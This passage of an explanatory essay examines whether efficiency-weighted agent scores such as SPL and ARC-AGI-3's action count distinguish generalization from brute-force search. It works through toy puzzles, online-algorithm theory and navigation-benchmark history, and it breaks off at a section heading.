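# Efficiency-weighted scoring of AI agents and whether it separates generalization from search

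## What efficiency-weighted scores are meant to detect

An efficiency-weighted score grades an AI agent, a system that acts step by step towards a goal, on whether it succeeds and how much it uses to do so. The evaluator multiplies success by a factor that shrinks as the agent uses more of a resource, usually steps. Robotics researchers have graded navigation this way for about eight years with a score called SPL. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of general intelligence, uses a similar score, called RHAE, in ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 set of unfamiliar games without instructions. People who favour these scores argue that an agent that succeeds by trying everything will score lower than one that works out how a new task behaves.

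### Three agents and a locked door

In a hypothetical puzzle, a locked door has four buttons under it (red, blue, green and yellow) and three lamps above it, and nobody tells the player anything else. The panel reads presses in groups of three. If a group matches a hidden code, the door opens. If it doesn't, each lamp corresponds to one press in the group and lights if that press was the right colour for its position. The panel then waits for another group. The code is blue, red, yellow.

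One agent presses buttons at random. Each group of three presses has a one in 64 chance of matching the code, so this agent needs 64 groups on average, or 192 presses. A second agent, the enumerator, tries the combinations in order from red-red-red and reaches the code on the twentieth, after 60 presses. A third agent, the rule-finder, presses red three times, and the middle lamp lights. Three blues light the first lamp, and three greens light none. The agent guesses that a lamp lights when the color in its position is correct, which leaves only yellow for the last position. It enters blue-red-yellow, and the door opens on the twelfth press.

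All three agents opened the door, so they have the same success rate. Efficiency weighting is meant to tell them apart. Suppose a person who has never seen the panel needs 12 presses, and the evaluator multiplies each success by 12 divided by the agent's own number of presses. The rule-finder then scores 1, the enumerator 0.2, and the random presser about 0.06 on a run of average length. The gap widens quickly on bigger puzzles. Six lamps have 4,096 possible codes, and trying them all takes up to 24,576 presses, while an agent that understands the lamps never needs more than 24.

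Each press in the door example is an *action*, a step that the environment registers. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's report, does not count reasoning steps, tool calls or retries inside the model as actions. An *attempt* is one complete try from a fresh start, so each agent above made a single attempt, however many groups it entered. The person's 12 presses are the *reference cost*, which the evaluator compares with the agent's total. In navigation, the reference cost is the length of the shortest path. Trying combinations on the door itself until one works is *environment search*. Trying them in reasoning, in code or on a simulated copy of the door is *internal search*, which an action count does not include.

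*Generalization* here means succeeding at a task unlike those the developers prepared the agent for, by inferring how the task works from little experience of it. The rule-finder's success in twelve presses counts as generalization only if nobody had trained it on a thousand lamp panels beforehand, but the press count is the same whether or not they had.

A language model acts through a *harness*, which *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes as the program that orchestrates calls to the model. The harness determines what the model observes, what it retains, which actions it can take and how much reasoning it does. In the door example, one harness might pass on a raw image while another reports "middle lamp lit" and keeps a log of past presses. The choice of harness can change a score greatly. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scores 38.3 out of 100 on the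 public ARC-AGI-3 games in a simple harness, but it has reached 100 in harnesses that people helped to design. An efficiency score therefore applies to a model and a harness together, and some of the inference it rewards may have been done by an engineer.

### Where the worry about brute force comes from

In 2019 François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, published the puzzle collection now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted puzzles that no one could solve from memory. The following year, 913 teams competed to solve them on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute force.

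Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) describe the winning program in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*. Its author wrote 142 grid operations by hand, such as rotating a grid or splitting it into objects. The program searched for a chain of these operations that turned every example input into its example output, then ran the chain on the test grid. The runner-up used 50 operations and a genetic algorithm, and scored within two points of the winner. Neither team thought its method was much of an advance, and the winner wrote, "I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI."

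The contest allowed only three guesses per test grid, but this limit made little difference because the program's search was entirely internal. It tested its chains against the examples on its own machine and submitted only those that passed. Moskvichev and colleagues exposed the program's limits by changing the puzzles, without measuring efficiency. They wrote ten new puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as copying or counting, and made them easier than the originals. People averaged at least 83% on every concept. The winning program ranged from 77% on extending a line to a boundary down to 23% on copying, which suggests that it hadn't grasped what copying is.

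Later systems scored higher by drawing more samples. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, had a language model write about 8,000 short programs per puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This solved half of a sample of the public test puzzles. With the best prompt, and before the model revised its programs, each doubling of the number of programs added about three points. Greenblatt disputes the comparison with the Kaggle winner's method, though this looks like a more expensive version of it. Nobody could draw 6,000 random Python programs and expect one of them to solve a puzzle. If a sample that small contains the answer, the model's guesses must already be close to it, which Greenblatt counts as a weak kind of learning. The argument is a good one, and it means that an agent can combine generalization with search, by understanding a puzzle well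 enough to cut a billion options to a few thousand and then trying them all.

OpenAI's o3 raised the same ambiguity. ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that a preview of the model solved 75.7% of a semi-private set with 6 samples per puzzle, at about $26 a puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, at about $4,560 a puzzle. ARC Prize responded by requiring every reported result to include efficiency. It also denied that brute force explained the score, arguing that no amount of extra computing would have gotten GPT-4 to the same score. Both positions are reasonable. But if a $4,560 solution can still show real adaptation to a new task, a high cost alone does not prove that an agent searched blindly.

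### Actions, attempts, computation and money

An evaluator who wants to penalize search has to choose carefully what to count, because an agent can easily move its search to where it isn't counted. Here are three ways the enumerator could work through the same twenty combinations, with the rule-finder for comparison. The evaluator counts only the presses in the successful attempt.

| How the agent finds the code | Presses in the successful attempt | Attempts | Combinations tried on a copy |
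|---|---|---|---|
| Enumerates on the door | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| Enumerates, starting afresh after each failure | 3 | 20 | 0 |
| Enumerates on a simulated copy | 3 | 1 | 20 |
| Infers what the lamps mean | 12 | 1 | 0 |

Counting actions penalizes an agent that tries every combination only if it does so on the door being scored. If it can restart without penalty or practise on a copy of the door, its trial presses aren't counted, and it finishes in nine fewer presses than an agent that works out the rule.

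The designers of ARC-AGI-3 deliberately chose to count actions. They list data, time, computing and risk as other resources they might have counted, and use the number of actions to represent them all, partly because evaluators can count a person's actions in the same way. They also say explicitly that the measure penalizes brute-forcing. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) uses much the same arithmetic to approximate how long a user has to wait, a purpose for which it hardly matters whether the agent understood anything. It multiplies the success of agents that operate a computer by the ratio of human steps to agent steps.

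A limit on attempts penalizes guessing and checking over repeated fresh starts. ARC Prize later cut the limit to two guesses per puzzle and also capped computing time, reasoning that brute-force search demonstrates skill and not intelligence. Only the computing cap restricts internal search, because it counts the computation used to produce the 8,000 programs and the 1,024 samples. It also penalizes an agent that thinks for a long time about the lamps without trying anything.

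Dollar cost is the loosest of these measures, though buyers care about it most. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argued that agent evaluations must control for cost, and plotted accuracy against dollars. But measuring dollars can give very different results from measuring computation. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) identified the models with the best accuracy for a given number of dollars or tokens, the units of text a model processes. Claude Opus 4.1 was among them on three of eight benchmarks when measured by tokens, but on only one when measured by dollars. Prices also change, so a dollar penalty falls on whichever kind of search is expensive at the time. ARC Prize has twice restated the cost of its 2024 runs of o3 to follow OpenAI's price list, though the runs themselves have not changed.

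### What a high or a low score would have to show

Evaluators who read an efficiency-weighted score as a measure of generalization are making a claim about its construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which uses that definition, reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks and found weaknesses in almost all of them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two older checks from psychology. Measures of the same ability should agree with one another, and they should agree less with measures of something else. In the door example, agents with high scores should also do well on a six-lamp panel or a panel with a different rule, and the scores should not depend mainly on which agent had the best harness.

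A high score does not by itself show generalization. An agent that has memorized blue-red-yellow needs only three presses and understands nothing. The ARC Prize Foundation has demonstrated this on its own benchmark by releasing a harness that scores 100% on all the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying human moves. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) reports that unintelligent strategies suffice in all 25 public games, and that repeating a single action is enough in eight of them. For official results, the foundation uses private games that developers have not seen, and it leaves public-set scores off its official leaderboard. This is surely right, but it means that much of the evidence for generalization comes from the novelty of the games, and the action count can only add to that evidence.

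Low scores can have other causes too. Suppose the rule-finder distrusts its guess and enters three more groups to check it. It opens the door on the twenty-first press and its score falls to 0.57, though most people would call the checking good scientific practice. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) does not score efficiency for this reason. It has 70 text games with hidden rules, and it doesn't penalize experiments that stay within a step limit. At least one person solved each game on a first try, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 18 games. Yet on the levels that both beat, the model averaged 46 steps and people 49, a difference well within chance. When the researchers told Gemini the rules, it won 69 games. It had mostly lacked the ability to find the rules, which was clear from its success rate but not from its step count. The comparison is a little unfair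 to step counts, since Gemini had presumably understood the levels it beat. Still, an evaluator looking only at those levels would have concluded that the model was as efficient as people.

Web agents that take fewer steps can also fail more often. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as the human reference because it explored each site widely, which helped it complete more tasks than its rivals. The rivals committed early to one plan and matched the human step count when they succeeded, but they tended to get stuck at dead ends.

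Safety evaluators can misread a score in two ways, each leading to a different bad decision. If they attribute a high score to generalization when the agent had a copy of the task or a clever harness, they will expect it to cope in settings where it has neither. If they take a low score for inability, they may clear a model that can do the dangerous thing with more compute. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worries mostly about the second mistake. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only when a model was allowed at least 10 million tokens per task. With a lower limit, the same model would have looked incapable of solving them.

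Someone who wants to break into a network cares whether an agent gets in and how much that costs, and has no reason to care whether it understood the system or tried every option. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) therefore call for results across a wide range of budgets. Results at high budgets indicate what a well-funded attacker could achieve, and results at low budgets indicate how many others could do the same. Greenblatt adds a reason to look at high budgets early. A task that an AI can do today at ten times the cost of human labour will probably cost far less within a few years, so even a clumsy, expensive success is advance warning of a cheaper one.

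## What a cost penalty can and cannot reveal in principle

The argument that efficiency is a sign of generalization goes back to Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, which takes account of a system's priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. ARC Prize still uses this definition, and the designers of ARC-AGI-3 turned it into a count of actions. The count leaves out much of the definition, and on some tasks an agent that memorized the answer ranks above the best possible reasoner.

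### Chollet's definition and the part an action count measures

*Priors* are what the system brings to a task before any practice. *Experience* is what it learns about the task from practice. *Generalization difficulty* is how far the task departs from what the practice covered. Chollet defines these terms formally using algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

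Take the shortest program that performs a task to the required standard. Priors are the share of that program that the system's starting state already supplies. Experience is the share that practice adds, counting only information that is relevant and new to the system. Generalization difficulty is the share still missing from the shortest program that does well in practice. For one task and one course of practice, the core of the formula is:

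generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet sums this over the possible courses of practice, weighting each by its probability, then averages over tasks, weighting each by the value of the skill. A system scores highest by mastering a task far from anything it practised, with little built-in knowledge. Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no general procedure finds shortest programs, so an evaluator needs an approximation.

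The number of actions an agent takes is a reasonable proxy for its experience during the test. The agent learns about a new game by acting and watching what happens, so an agent that finishes in 12 actions has had only 12 chances to learn. The proxy is rough, because an action that confirms what the agent already knows counts as much as one that reveals the whole solution.

A penalty on action count doesn't limit a model's priors or earlier training. Chollet's formula for intelligence has both priors and experience in the denominator, so earlier training should lower a model's intelligence whichever of the two it counts as. The action count includes neither. ARC Prize itself warns that unlimited priors or training data let developers "buy" skill for a system, which masks how well it generalizes.

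The foundation thinks this has already happened to its older puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the numbers in a puzzle by the colours ARC assigns to them, such as green for 3, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The foundation infers that the model was trained on a lot of ARC data. It also describes how a lab could have a model generate new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning, millions of times. A model trained this way would have little left to learn during the test.

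*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, expresses doubt that intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Evaluators need only this weaker claim. But efficiency can also have other causes, and a very small example shows how badly these can mislead evaluators.

### Ten identical doors

A prize is equally likely to be behind any of ten identical doors. An agent opens one door at a time until it finds the prize. Because the evaluator knows where the prize is, the reference is one opening, and an agent that needs k openings scores 1/k.

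An agent without information can do no better than open the doors in turn. Whatever order it chooses, the prize is equally likely to be first, second or tenth in that order, so its average score is:

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) / 10 = 0.293

Opening a door twice wastes a turn. Thinking harder doesn't help, because finding one door empty gives no information about which of the other nine to open next. If the evaluator squares the ratio, as ARC-AGI-3 does, the average drops to 0.155.

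| Agent | Average score | Average with the ratio squared |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random and forgets which doors it opened | 0.256 | 0.144 |
| Opens the doors in turn | 0.293 | 0.155 |
| Reasons perfectly, without information | 0.293 | 0.155 |
| Knows that the prize is behind one of five doors | 0.457 | 0.293 |
| Knows that the prize is behind one of two doors | 0.750 | 0.625 |
| Memorized the right door | 1.000 | 1.000 |

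The score does separate out one kind of brute force, since the forgetful guesser ranks last, though not by much. Among the other agents, rank depends entirely on what each knew before opening any doors. The perfect reasoner ties with exhaustive search because a perfect reasoner would also search exhaustively here. The memorizer beats both, and a harsher penalty widens its lead. Squaring the ratio makes its score 6.5 times the reasoner's, up from 3.4 times. Even a partial leak can change the ranking. An agent that has memorized the answers to three tasks in ten, and opens doors in turn on the rest, averages 0.505, which no agent without leaked answers can match.

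A defender of efficiency-weighted scores could fairly object that nobody would build a benchmark out of identical doors. Suppose instead that the ten doors stand in a row, and opening an empty one lights an arrow pointing towards the prize. An agent that understands the arrows always opens the middle door of those still possible. It needs at most four openings and scores 0.408 on average, while an agent that ignores the arrows and opens the doors in order still averages 0.293. With a thousand doors, the first agent needs at most ten openings and averages 0.116, against 0.007 for the second. The first agent's average is now about 15 times the second's, so the score does separate understanding from search here, as its defenders claim.

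The memorizer still scores 1.0, however. The other scores are hard to interpret because they are measured against a reference of one opening, which an agent that doesn't know where the prize is can match only by luck. The agent that handled a thousand doors perfectly scored 0.116, less than half of what blind enumeration scores on ten doors.

### Grading a searcher against what searchers can achieve

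Computer scientists have studied this problem for decades under the name of online algorithms, which must act before they have all the relevant information. The usual measure is the *competitive ratio*, which is the algorithm's cost divided by what the cost would have been had it known everything in advance, in the worst case over all possible inputs. For the ten doors the ratio is 10, since the prize may be behind the last door opened.

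An efficiency-weighted score with an all-knowing reference is roughly the inverse of this ratio. But theorists judge algorithms against the lowest ratio that any algorithm could guarantee, rather than against a ratio of 1.

The classic case is a searcher on an endless straight road. The target is at some distance D, but the searcher knows neither the distance nor the direction. It walks 1 unit to the right, returns to the start, walks 2 units to the left, returns, walks 4 to the right, and keeps doubling. The worst luck is for the target to be a hair beyond a turning point, say at distance 2^n. The searcher turns back just short of it, goes out to 2^(n+1) on the other side, comes back, and only then reaches the target. Its total walk is:

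2 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n+1)) + 2^n = 9 × 2^n − 2

The ratio therefore approaches 9. According to *Online Searching with Turn Cost*, Beck and Newman first proved that no strategy can guarantee a lower one. A searcher who knows the distance can guarantee a ratio of 3 by walking D one way and, if the target isn't there, walking back and then D the other way, according to *Revisiting the Problem of Searching on a Line* (2013). A searcher who also knows the direction gets 1. As efficiency scores, these worst-case ratios become 0.11, 0.33 and 1. All three searchers use the best possible strategy, so their scores differ only because they started with different information.

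Randomness also helps, so it isn't necessarily a sign of blind search. Bubeck, Coester and Rabani (2022), in *Shortest Paths without a Map, but with an Entropic Regularizer*, report that a searcher on the same road can lower the ratio to about 4.59 on average by randomizing in the best way. They explain that a searcher who randomizes is hard to predict, so the designer of a bad case can't place the target where the searcher will look last. The guarantees get worse with more roads. If k roads leave the starting point, the best ratio without randomness is 2k^k/(k−1)^(k−1) + 1. For ten roads that is about 53, so a perfect searcher could score 0.02.

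Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1991), in *Shortest paths without a map*, consider a traveller who knows where the goal is but discovers obstacles only on the way. If the obstacles are squares of equal size, a sensible rule for walking round them keeps the trip to about 50% above the shortest path, and no rule guarantees better. If the obstacles can be long thin walls, no rule can guarantee a trip within any fixed multiple of the shortest path. The proof puts the goal n units ahead and, at each unit, places a wall of length n directly in front of the traveller. Getting round all n walls takes the traveller a distance on the order of n². But a line further to the side crosses only about √n of the walls, so the shortest path is on the order of n^1.5. The ratio between the two distances grows at least as fast as √n, so even a flawless traveller's efficiency score falls towards zero as the course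 gets longer.

This applies to SPL, which compares an agent's path with the shortest one. In *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024) point out that even a person could not reach an SPL of 1 without knowing where the target is.

One fix is to compare agents with the best possible explorer. *Searching a fixed graph* (Koutsoupias, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 1996) defines such a standard for a searcher who has a map but doesn't know where the target is. The standard, called the *search ratio*, is the lowest competitive ratio that any route through the map can guarantee. Under it, the agent that opens ten doors in turn correctly gets full marks.

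Knowing the best score an uninformed agent can expect also helps evaluators catch leaks. Over a hundred new sets of ten identical doors, an uninformed agent will average close to 0.293 and almost never above 0.4. If an agent averages 0.6, the evaluator can be nearly certain that it had information about the doors. A high efficiency score on a task without structure is therefore evidence of contamination, and benchmark designers could include a few such tasks as a check.

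The best explorer is often very hard to compute. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis also studied a traveller with a map of roads, some of which snow may have blocked. Finding a strategy that guarantees a given ratio is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no fast method is known. The same difficulty arises in allocating goods to buyers who arrive one by one. *Combinatorial Philosopher Inequalities* (2025) contrasts two standards for this problem, the prophet, who sees every buyer's valuation in advance, and the philosopher, who has no foresight but can compute without limit. *Philosopher and Prophet Inequalities for Divisible Items* (2026) proves that the philosopher's best policy can be intractable even where the prophet's is easy to find.

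References that assume full knowledge of the environment probably owe much of their appeal to being easy to compute. Any laptop can find the shortest path through a known building, but the best way to explore an unknown one may be infeasible to compute. Counting the actions people take as they explore gives a practical reference, though people don't explore perfectly.

### Regret, and what a single attempt leaves out

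Bandit problems offer another way to account for exploration. A player faces K slot machines with unknown average payouts and chooses one machine in each of n rounds. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, define *regret* as the gap between what the player earned and what the best single machine would have earned over the same rounds. In the simplest version, the expected loss is:

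n × (average payout of the best machine) − (sum of the average payouts of the machines chosen)

If the best machine pays 0.6 on average and another pays 0.5, each pull of the worse one adds 0.1 to the player's expected regret, so 50 pulls give an expected regret of 5.

Regret compares the player's results with those of choosing the best machine at the start and staying with it. The player could have done this but didn't know which machine was best. Regret therefore still contains some hindsight, but theorists know how much regret is unavoidable. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves that for any algorithm there are problems with K machines and n rounds on which regret grows at least in proportion to √(Kn). A good player can keep close to that rate, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero as early exploration leads to better choices later.

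Suppose the prize in the ten-door example stays behind the same door for 100 rounds and the agent opens one door per round. An agent that tries the doors in turn and then sticks with the right one wins 95.5 rounds on average. An agent that guesses afresh each time wins 10 on average, and the memorizer wins all 100. On a single attempt, the two uninformed agents scored 0.293 and 0.256, too close to tell apart without many trials. Over 100 rounds, the agent that learns is easy to distinguish from the one that keeps guessing, and the memorizer averages fewer than five more wins than the learner.

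This is a good argument for tests in which an agent can reuse what it has learned. ARC-AGI-3 partly allows this, because each game has several levels and the later ones rely on concepts from the earlier ones. An agent that explores carefully on the first level can make up for the extra actions if its discoveries shorten the later levels.

### When a low count is evidence of generalization

A low action count is evidence of generalization only to the extent that an agent that generalizes is more likely to achieve it than one that doesn't. If the task is to find the right door among ten identical ones, an agent that reasons and an agent that tries each door in turn are equally likely to finish quickly. An agent that has memorized the right door is more likely to finish quickly than either, so a quick finish is, if anything, evidence of memory. Four conditions must hold before a quick finish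 is evidence of generalization.

The task has to be new in the respects that matter. Hoftijzer and colleagues trained a navigation agent in 20 simulated houses where all kitchens had red walls, bedrooms green and living rooms blue. They then tested it in houses with different layouts. When they also changed the wall colours, its success rate fell by 69%. The agent had learned to find a fridge by looking for red walls. In a new house with the old colours, that shortcut would have led it to the kitchen quickly, and an evaluator could easily have concluded that it understood where people keep fridges.

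The agent must also lack private knowledge of the particular task. An entirely new kind of task can still leak, for example if the model's training data included a walkthrough or an engineer wrote a hint into the harness. The three leaked answers in ten that raised an enumerator's score to 0.505 would be enough to spoil a ranking, and an evaluator could not detect them from the action counts of a single task.

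The reference should come from someone who also had to explore. A bad reference doesn't necessarily change how two agents rank on the same task, but it makes their scores hard to use, as with the 0.116 for a perfect search of a thousand doors. Averaging such scores across a benchmark mixes how well the agent explored with how much exploring each task required.

A better reference does not help on tasks without structure, though. Suppose the evaluator sets the reference for the ten identical doors at 5.5 openings, the average for an uninformed agent, and caps the score at 1. The enumerator and the perfect reasoner both rise to 0.855, still tied and below the memorizer. To separate the enumerator from the reasoner, the task needs a pattern that lets an agent rule out many options after seeing a few. The arrows and the lamps in the locked-door puzzle both provide one.

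An agent needs priors to infer a pattern. An arrow, for example, helps only an agent that already suspects it points at something. An evaluator therefore can't remove priors from the test and can only try to equalize them across test-takers. Even when all four conditions hold, a low count is evidence only against environment search, not internal search.

### Can benchmark design meet the conditions?

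Defenders of efficiency-weighted scores can reply that a careful benchmark designer can meet these conditions. ARC-AGI-3 is the most thorough attempt so far. The foundation designed its private games, 110 of the 135, to be unlike the public ones. To check for novelty, it considers two games probably too similar if one program can solve both and is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. To equalize prior knowledge, the games draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. They leave out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions like green for "go". Official results come from models without a harness built for the games, and the human counts come from people playing each game for the first time.

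To ensure that games have structure, the designers require that random play wins a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, and that at least two of the ten people who try a game finish all of it. The second rule is much more informative. A lock with 20,000 equally likely codes and no lamps would pass the first rule, even though nobody could infer anything about the code. But if members of the public finish a strange game within about 20 minutes, it must have a pattern that people can find.

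The reply is largely right about the reference and structure, but weaker on novelty and priors. The program-length test compares games with one another, but novelty depends on how they compare with a model's training data, which outsiders can't inspect. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 also had private test sets, and the foundation believes that heavy training on similar puzzles got around them. Restricting a game to core knowledge limits only what a player needs to know, so a model trained on thousands of puzzle games would still have far more relevant experience than a first-time human player. The foundation can rule out leaked answers by writing new games after a model's training has ended, but ruling out practice on similar games requires the developer to disclose what the model trained on.

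## How robot navigation scored efficiency, and the faults it found

By 2018, researchers training agents to navigate simulated buildings had already run into the problems of prior exposure and fair comparison. Some tested agents in unfamiliar buildings, while others tested an agent in the building where it had trained for days or weeks. Some counted an episode as a success once the agent came near the goal, even if it had not recognized that it was there. Eleven researchers from universities and companies formed a working group to agree on common rules, hoping for the kind of progress that shared tasks had brought to computer vision. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) sets out the group's recommendations, including the use of SPL (Success weighted by Path Length) as the main score.

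### How SPL works

The group wanted a single number that was easy to interpret. This was awkward, because navigation has several sides, including how close an agent gets to its goal and how long it takes. The group settled on this average:

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

N is the number of test episodes, each with one start and one goal. Sᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeds in episode i and 0 if it fails. lᵢ is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. Dividing by the larger of the two lengths keeps the score from exceeding 1 when an agent stops short of the goal but close enough to succeed.

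The group gave three examples, shown here with ten episodes. An agent that succeeds in five, taking the shortest path each time, scores 5 × 1 / 10 = 0.5. An agent that succeeds in all ten, on paths twice as long as necessary, also scores 10 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.5. An agent that succeeds in five, on paths twice as long as necessary, scores 0.25.

Of the two agents that score 0.5, one fails half the time but takes the shortest path when it succeeds, as might happen if it had memorized half the buildings. The other always finds the goal, perhaps by searching systematically. Dividing SPL by the success rate distinguishes them, because it gives the average efficiency of successful episodes, which is 1 for the first agent and 0.5 for the second. This requires both numbers to be published, as they usually are in navigation papers.

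Anderson and colleagues called SPL a stringent measure. They expected 0.5 to be a good score in a complex, unfamiliar building, and suggested calibrating each set of tests by measuring how well people do. People have been measured on Room-to-Room, a test in which agents follow written directions through scanned buildings. *Scaling Data Generation in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2023) lists people at 86% success with an SPL of 0.76, and its own agent at 80% with an SPL of 0.70. Dividing SPL by the success rate shows how direct the successful routes were, and gives about 0.88 for both. People therefore scored higher mainly because they arrived more often.

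### Stumbling on the goal, and knowing the building already

The group recommended testing whether an agent understood its task with a special action, DONE, rather than relying on path length. The agent uses DONE to signal that it has finished. The evaluator checks the agent's position only at that moment, so an agent that walks past the goal without signalling fails. The group argued that an agent should know it has reached the goal and not merely stumble on it.

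This rule matters in practice. In *StopWatch*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find household objects and tested it on 3,000 episodes. It came within 0.25 m of the target in 76% of them but succeeded in only 52%. When the researchers told the same agent which objects were in view and how far away the target was, it succeeded in 89%. In another test, a rival system reached a flower vase at step 40, turned away and stopped 7.4 m from it at step 280. The old rule would have counted that episode as a quick success. A correct DONE shows only that the agent recognized its target, which it could have found by wandering through every room.

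The working group also asked researchers to measure and report any prior exposure an agent had to the test building. Tan, Yu and Bansal (2019) show why in *Learning to Navigate Unseen Environments*, where they tested one method on Room-to-Room under three sets of conditions.

| Conditions | Average path | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run in an unfamiliar building | 11.7 m | 51.5% | 0.47 |
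| Beam search, with all walking counted | 687 m | 68.9% | 0.01 |
| Exploration and training in the building first, not counted | 9.8 m | 63.9% | 0.61 |

With beam search, the agent collects many possible routes through the building, ranks them and submits the best. This raised the success rate by 17 points, but SPL fell to almost zero because the path length included all the routes. This is good evidence that efficiency-weighted scores reveal environment search. But SPL rose to 0.61 when the agent explored the building beforehand and the researchers, like an earlier team, left that exploration out of the path length. Tan and colleagues reported the three conditions separately, as the working group had asked. A reader who saw only the 0.61 could easily have mistaken it for better navigation in an unknown building.

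The same thing happened on the public leaderboard. In July 2023, four of the top seven places by success rate belonged to beam-search entries with an SPL of 0.01. Ranking by SPL instead removed all four from the top seven, but three of the seven places then went to agents that had explored the buildings in advance, a kind of search that SPL does not penalize.

Anderson and colleagues had proposed handling this by allowing an agent a fixed amount of exploration before the test, say 500 m, then 1,000 m and 2,000 m, and plotting its performance at each allowance. One agent might lead throughout, or one might do best with little exploration and another with a lot. This is an early example of a *budget curve*, a plot of success against the resources an agent may use. The 0.47 and the 0.61 would be two points on one curve, so evaluators wouldn't have to choose one as the agent's real score.

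Meher, He and colleagues (2026), one of whom belonged to the original group, later varied the budget for the search itself in *Racing the Clock*. They told an agent how many actions it had left and counted how many objects of a given kind it found. In one house with 16 chairs, it found one chair with 150 actions, 13 with 400 and all 16 with 800. The longer routes differed substantially from the shorter ones and did not simply continue them. Cutting off a long run therefore doesn't always show what an agent would do on a small budget, because the agent may search differently if it knows it has few actions left.

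### Near misses and noisy averages

Two years after the first recommendations, *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) set out rules for tests in which an agent must find an object such as a chair. It listed four faults of SPL that specialists knew about but others might not.

One fault was that all failures score the same. An agent that crosses 30 m of an unfamiliar building and stops a centimetre outside the permitted radius gets zero, and so does an agent that never moves. This is more a fault in measuring success than in measuring efficiency, but it also weakens any inference about intelligence. The agent tested by Liu and colleagues explored well but was bad at recognizing what it had found, and an agent with the opposite strengths could get the same score. *Answering Without Arriving* (2026) therefore reports both SPL and how much closer each agent got to its target.

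Errors in the test can also turn successes into zeros. Liu and colleagues found cases where an agent looking for a couch stopped at one and failed because the label read "sofa". After they corrected the names, dropped faulty episodes and revised the success rule, the program that had generated their agent's training examples succeeded 96% of the time, up from 72%. Adjusting the efficiency factor could not have revealed these errors, because SPL multiplies it by zero whenever the test records a failure.

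High variance was another fault on the list. Suppose an agent always takes nearly the same path, with efficiency r, but slight errors in its movement mean that it stops inside the permitted radius with probability q and outside it otherwise. Its score in one episode is r with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q. The average score is qr and the average squared score is qr², so the variance is:

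qr² − (qr)² = q(1 − q)r²

With q = 0.5 and r = 0.9, the variance is 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.2025, and the standard deviation is 0.45. Averaging over 100 independent episodes divides the variance by 100, so the standard error is 0.045. The agent's expected SPL is 0.45, but a typical 95% interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.54, even though the agent's path never changed.

The formula that Batra and colleagues printed multiplies q(1 − q) by the square of the average SPL instead of the square of the path efficiency, and it doesn't divide by the number of episodes. In this example it gives 0.25 × 0.45² = 0.051, which is a quarter of the true variance for one episode and 25 times the true variance for the average of 100. Their conclusion still holds, since a score this noisy needs many episodes.

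This is purely a fault of measurement, and it comes mostly from the yes-or-no success criterion. The plain success rate in the example has a standard error of 0.05 on an average of 0.5, the same 10% relative error. But multiplying efficiency by success makes efficiency much harder to measure. Suppose another agent also succeeds half the time, with a path efficiency of 0.8. A handful of successful episodes would show that its paths are longer. To detect the same difference from SPL alone, where the expected scores are 0.45 and 0.40, an evaluator would need roughly 560 episodes per agent just to reach the usual 95% threshold.

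Researchers now use larger tests. *HTCE* (2026) reports 95% intervals of ±2.1 to ±2.8 points on tests of 1,000 to 2,195 episodes. *OpenFlyV2* (2026), which covers flying robots, compares models on the same episodes, so that no model is scored on a harder set than the others. More episodes are less helpful for showing that an agent can cope with new buildings. *Hierarchical Fast-Slow ReAct Agent for Zero-Shot Object-Goal Navigation* (2026) reports that one standard test has 2,000 episodes in 20 buildings and another has 2,195 in only 11. Intervals that treat every episode as independent are probably too narrow for conclusions about buildings in general.

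### Free turns and forgiving distances

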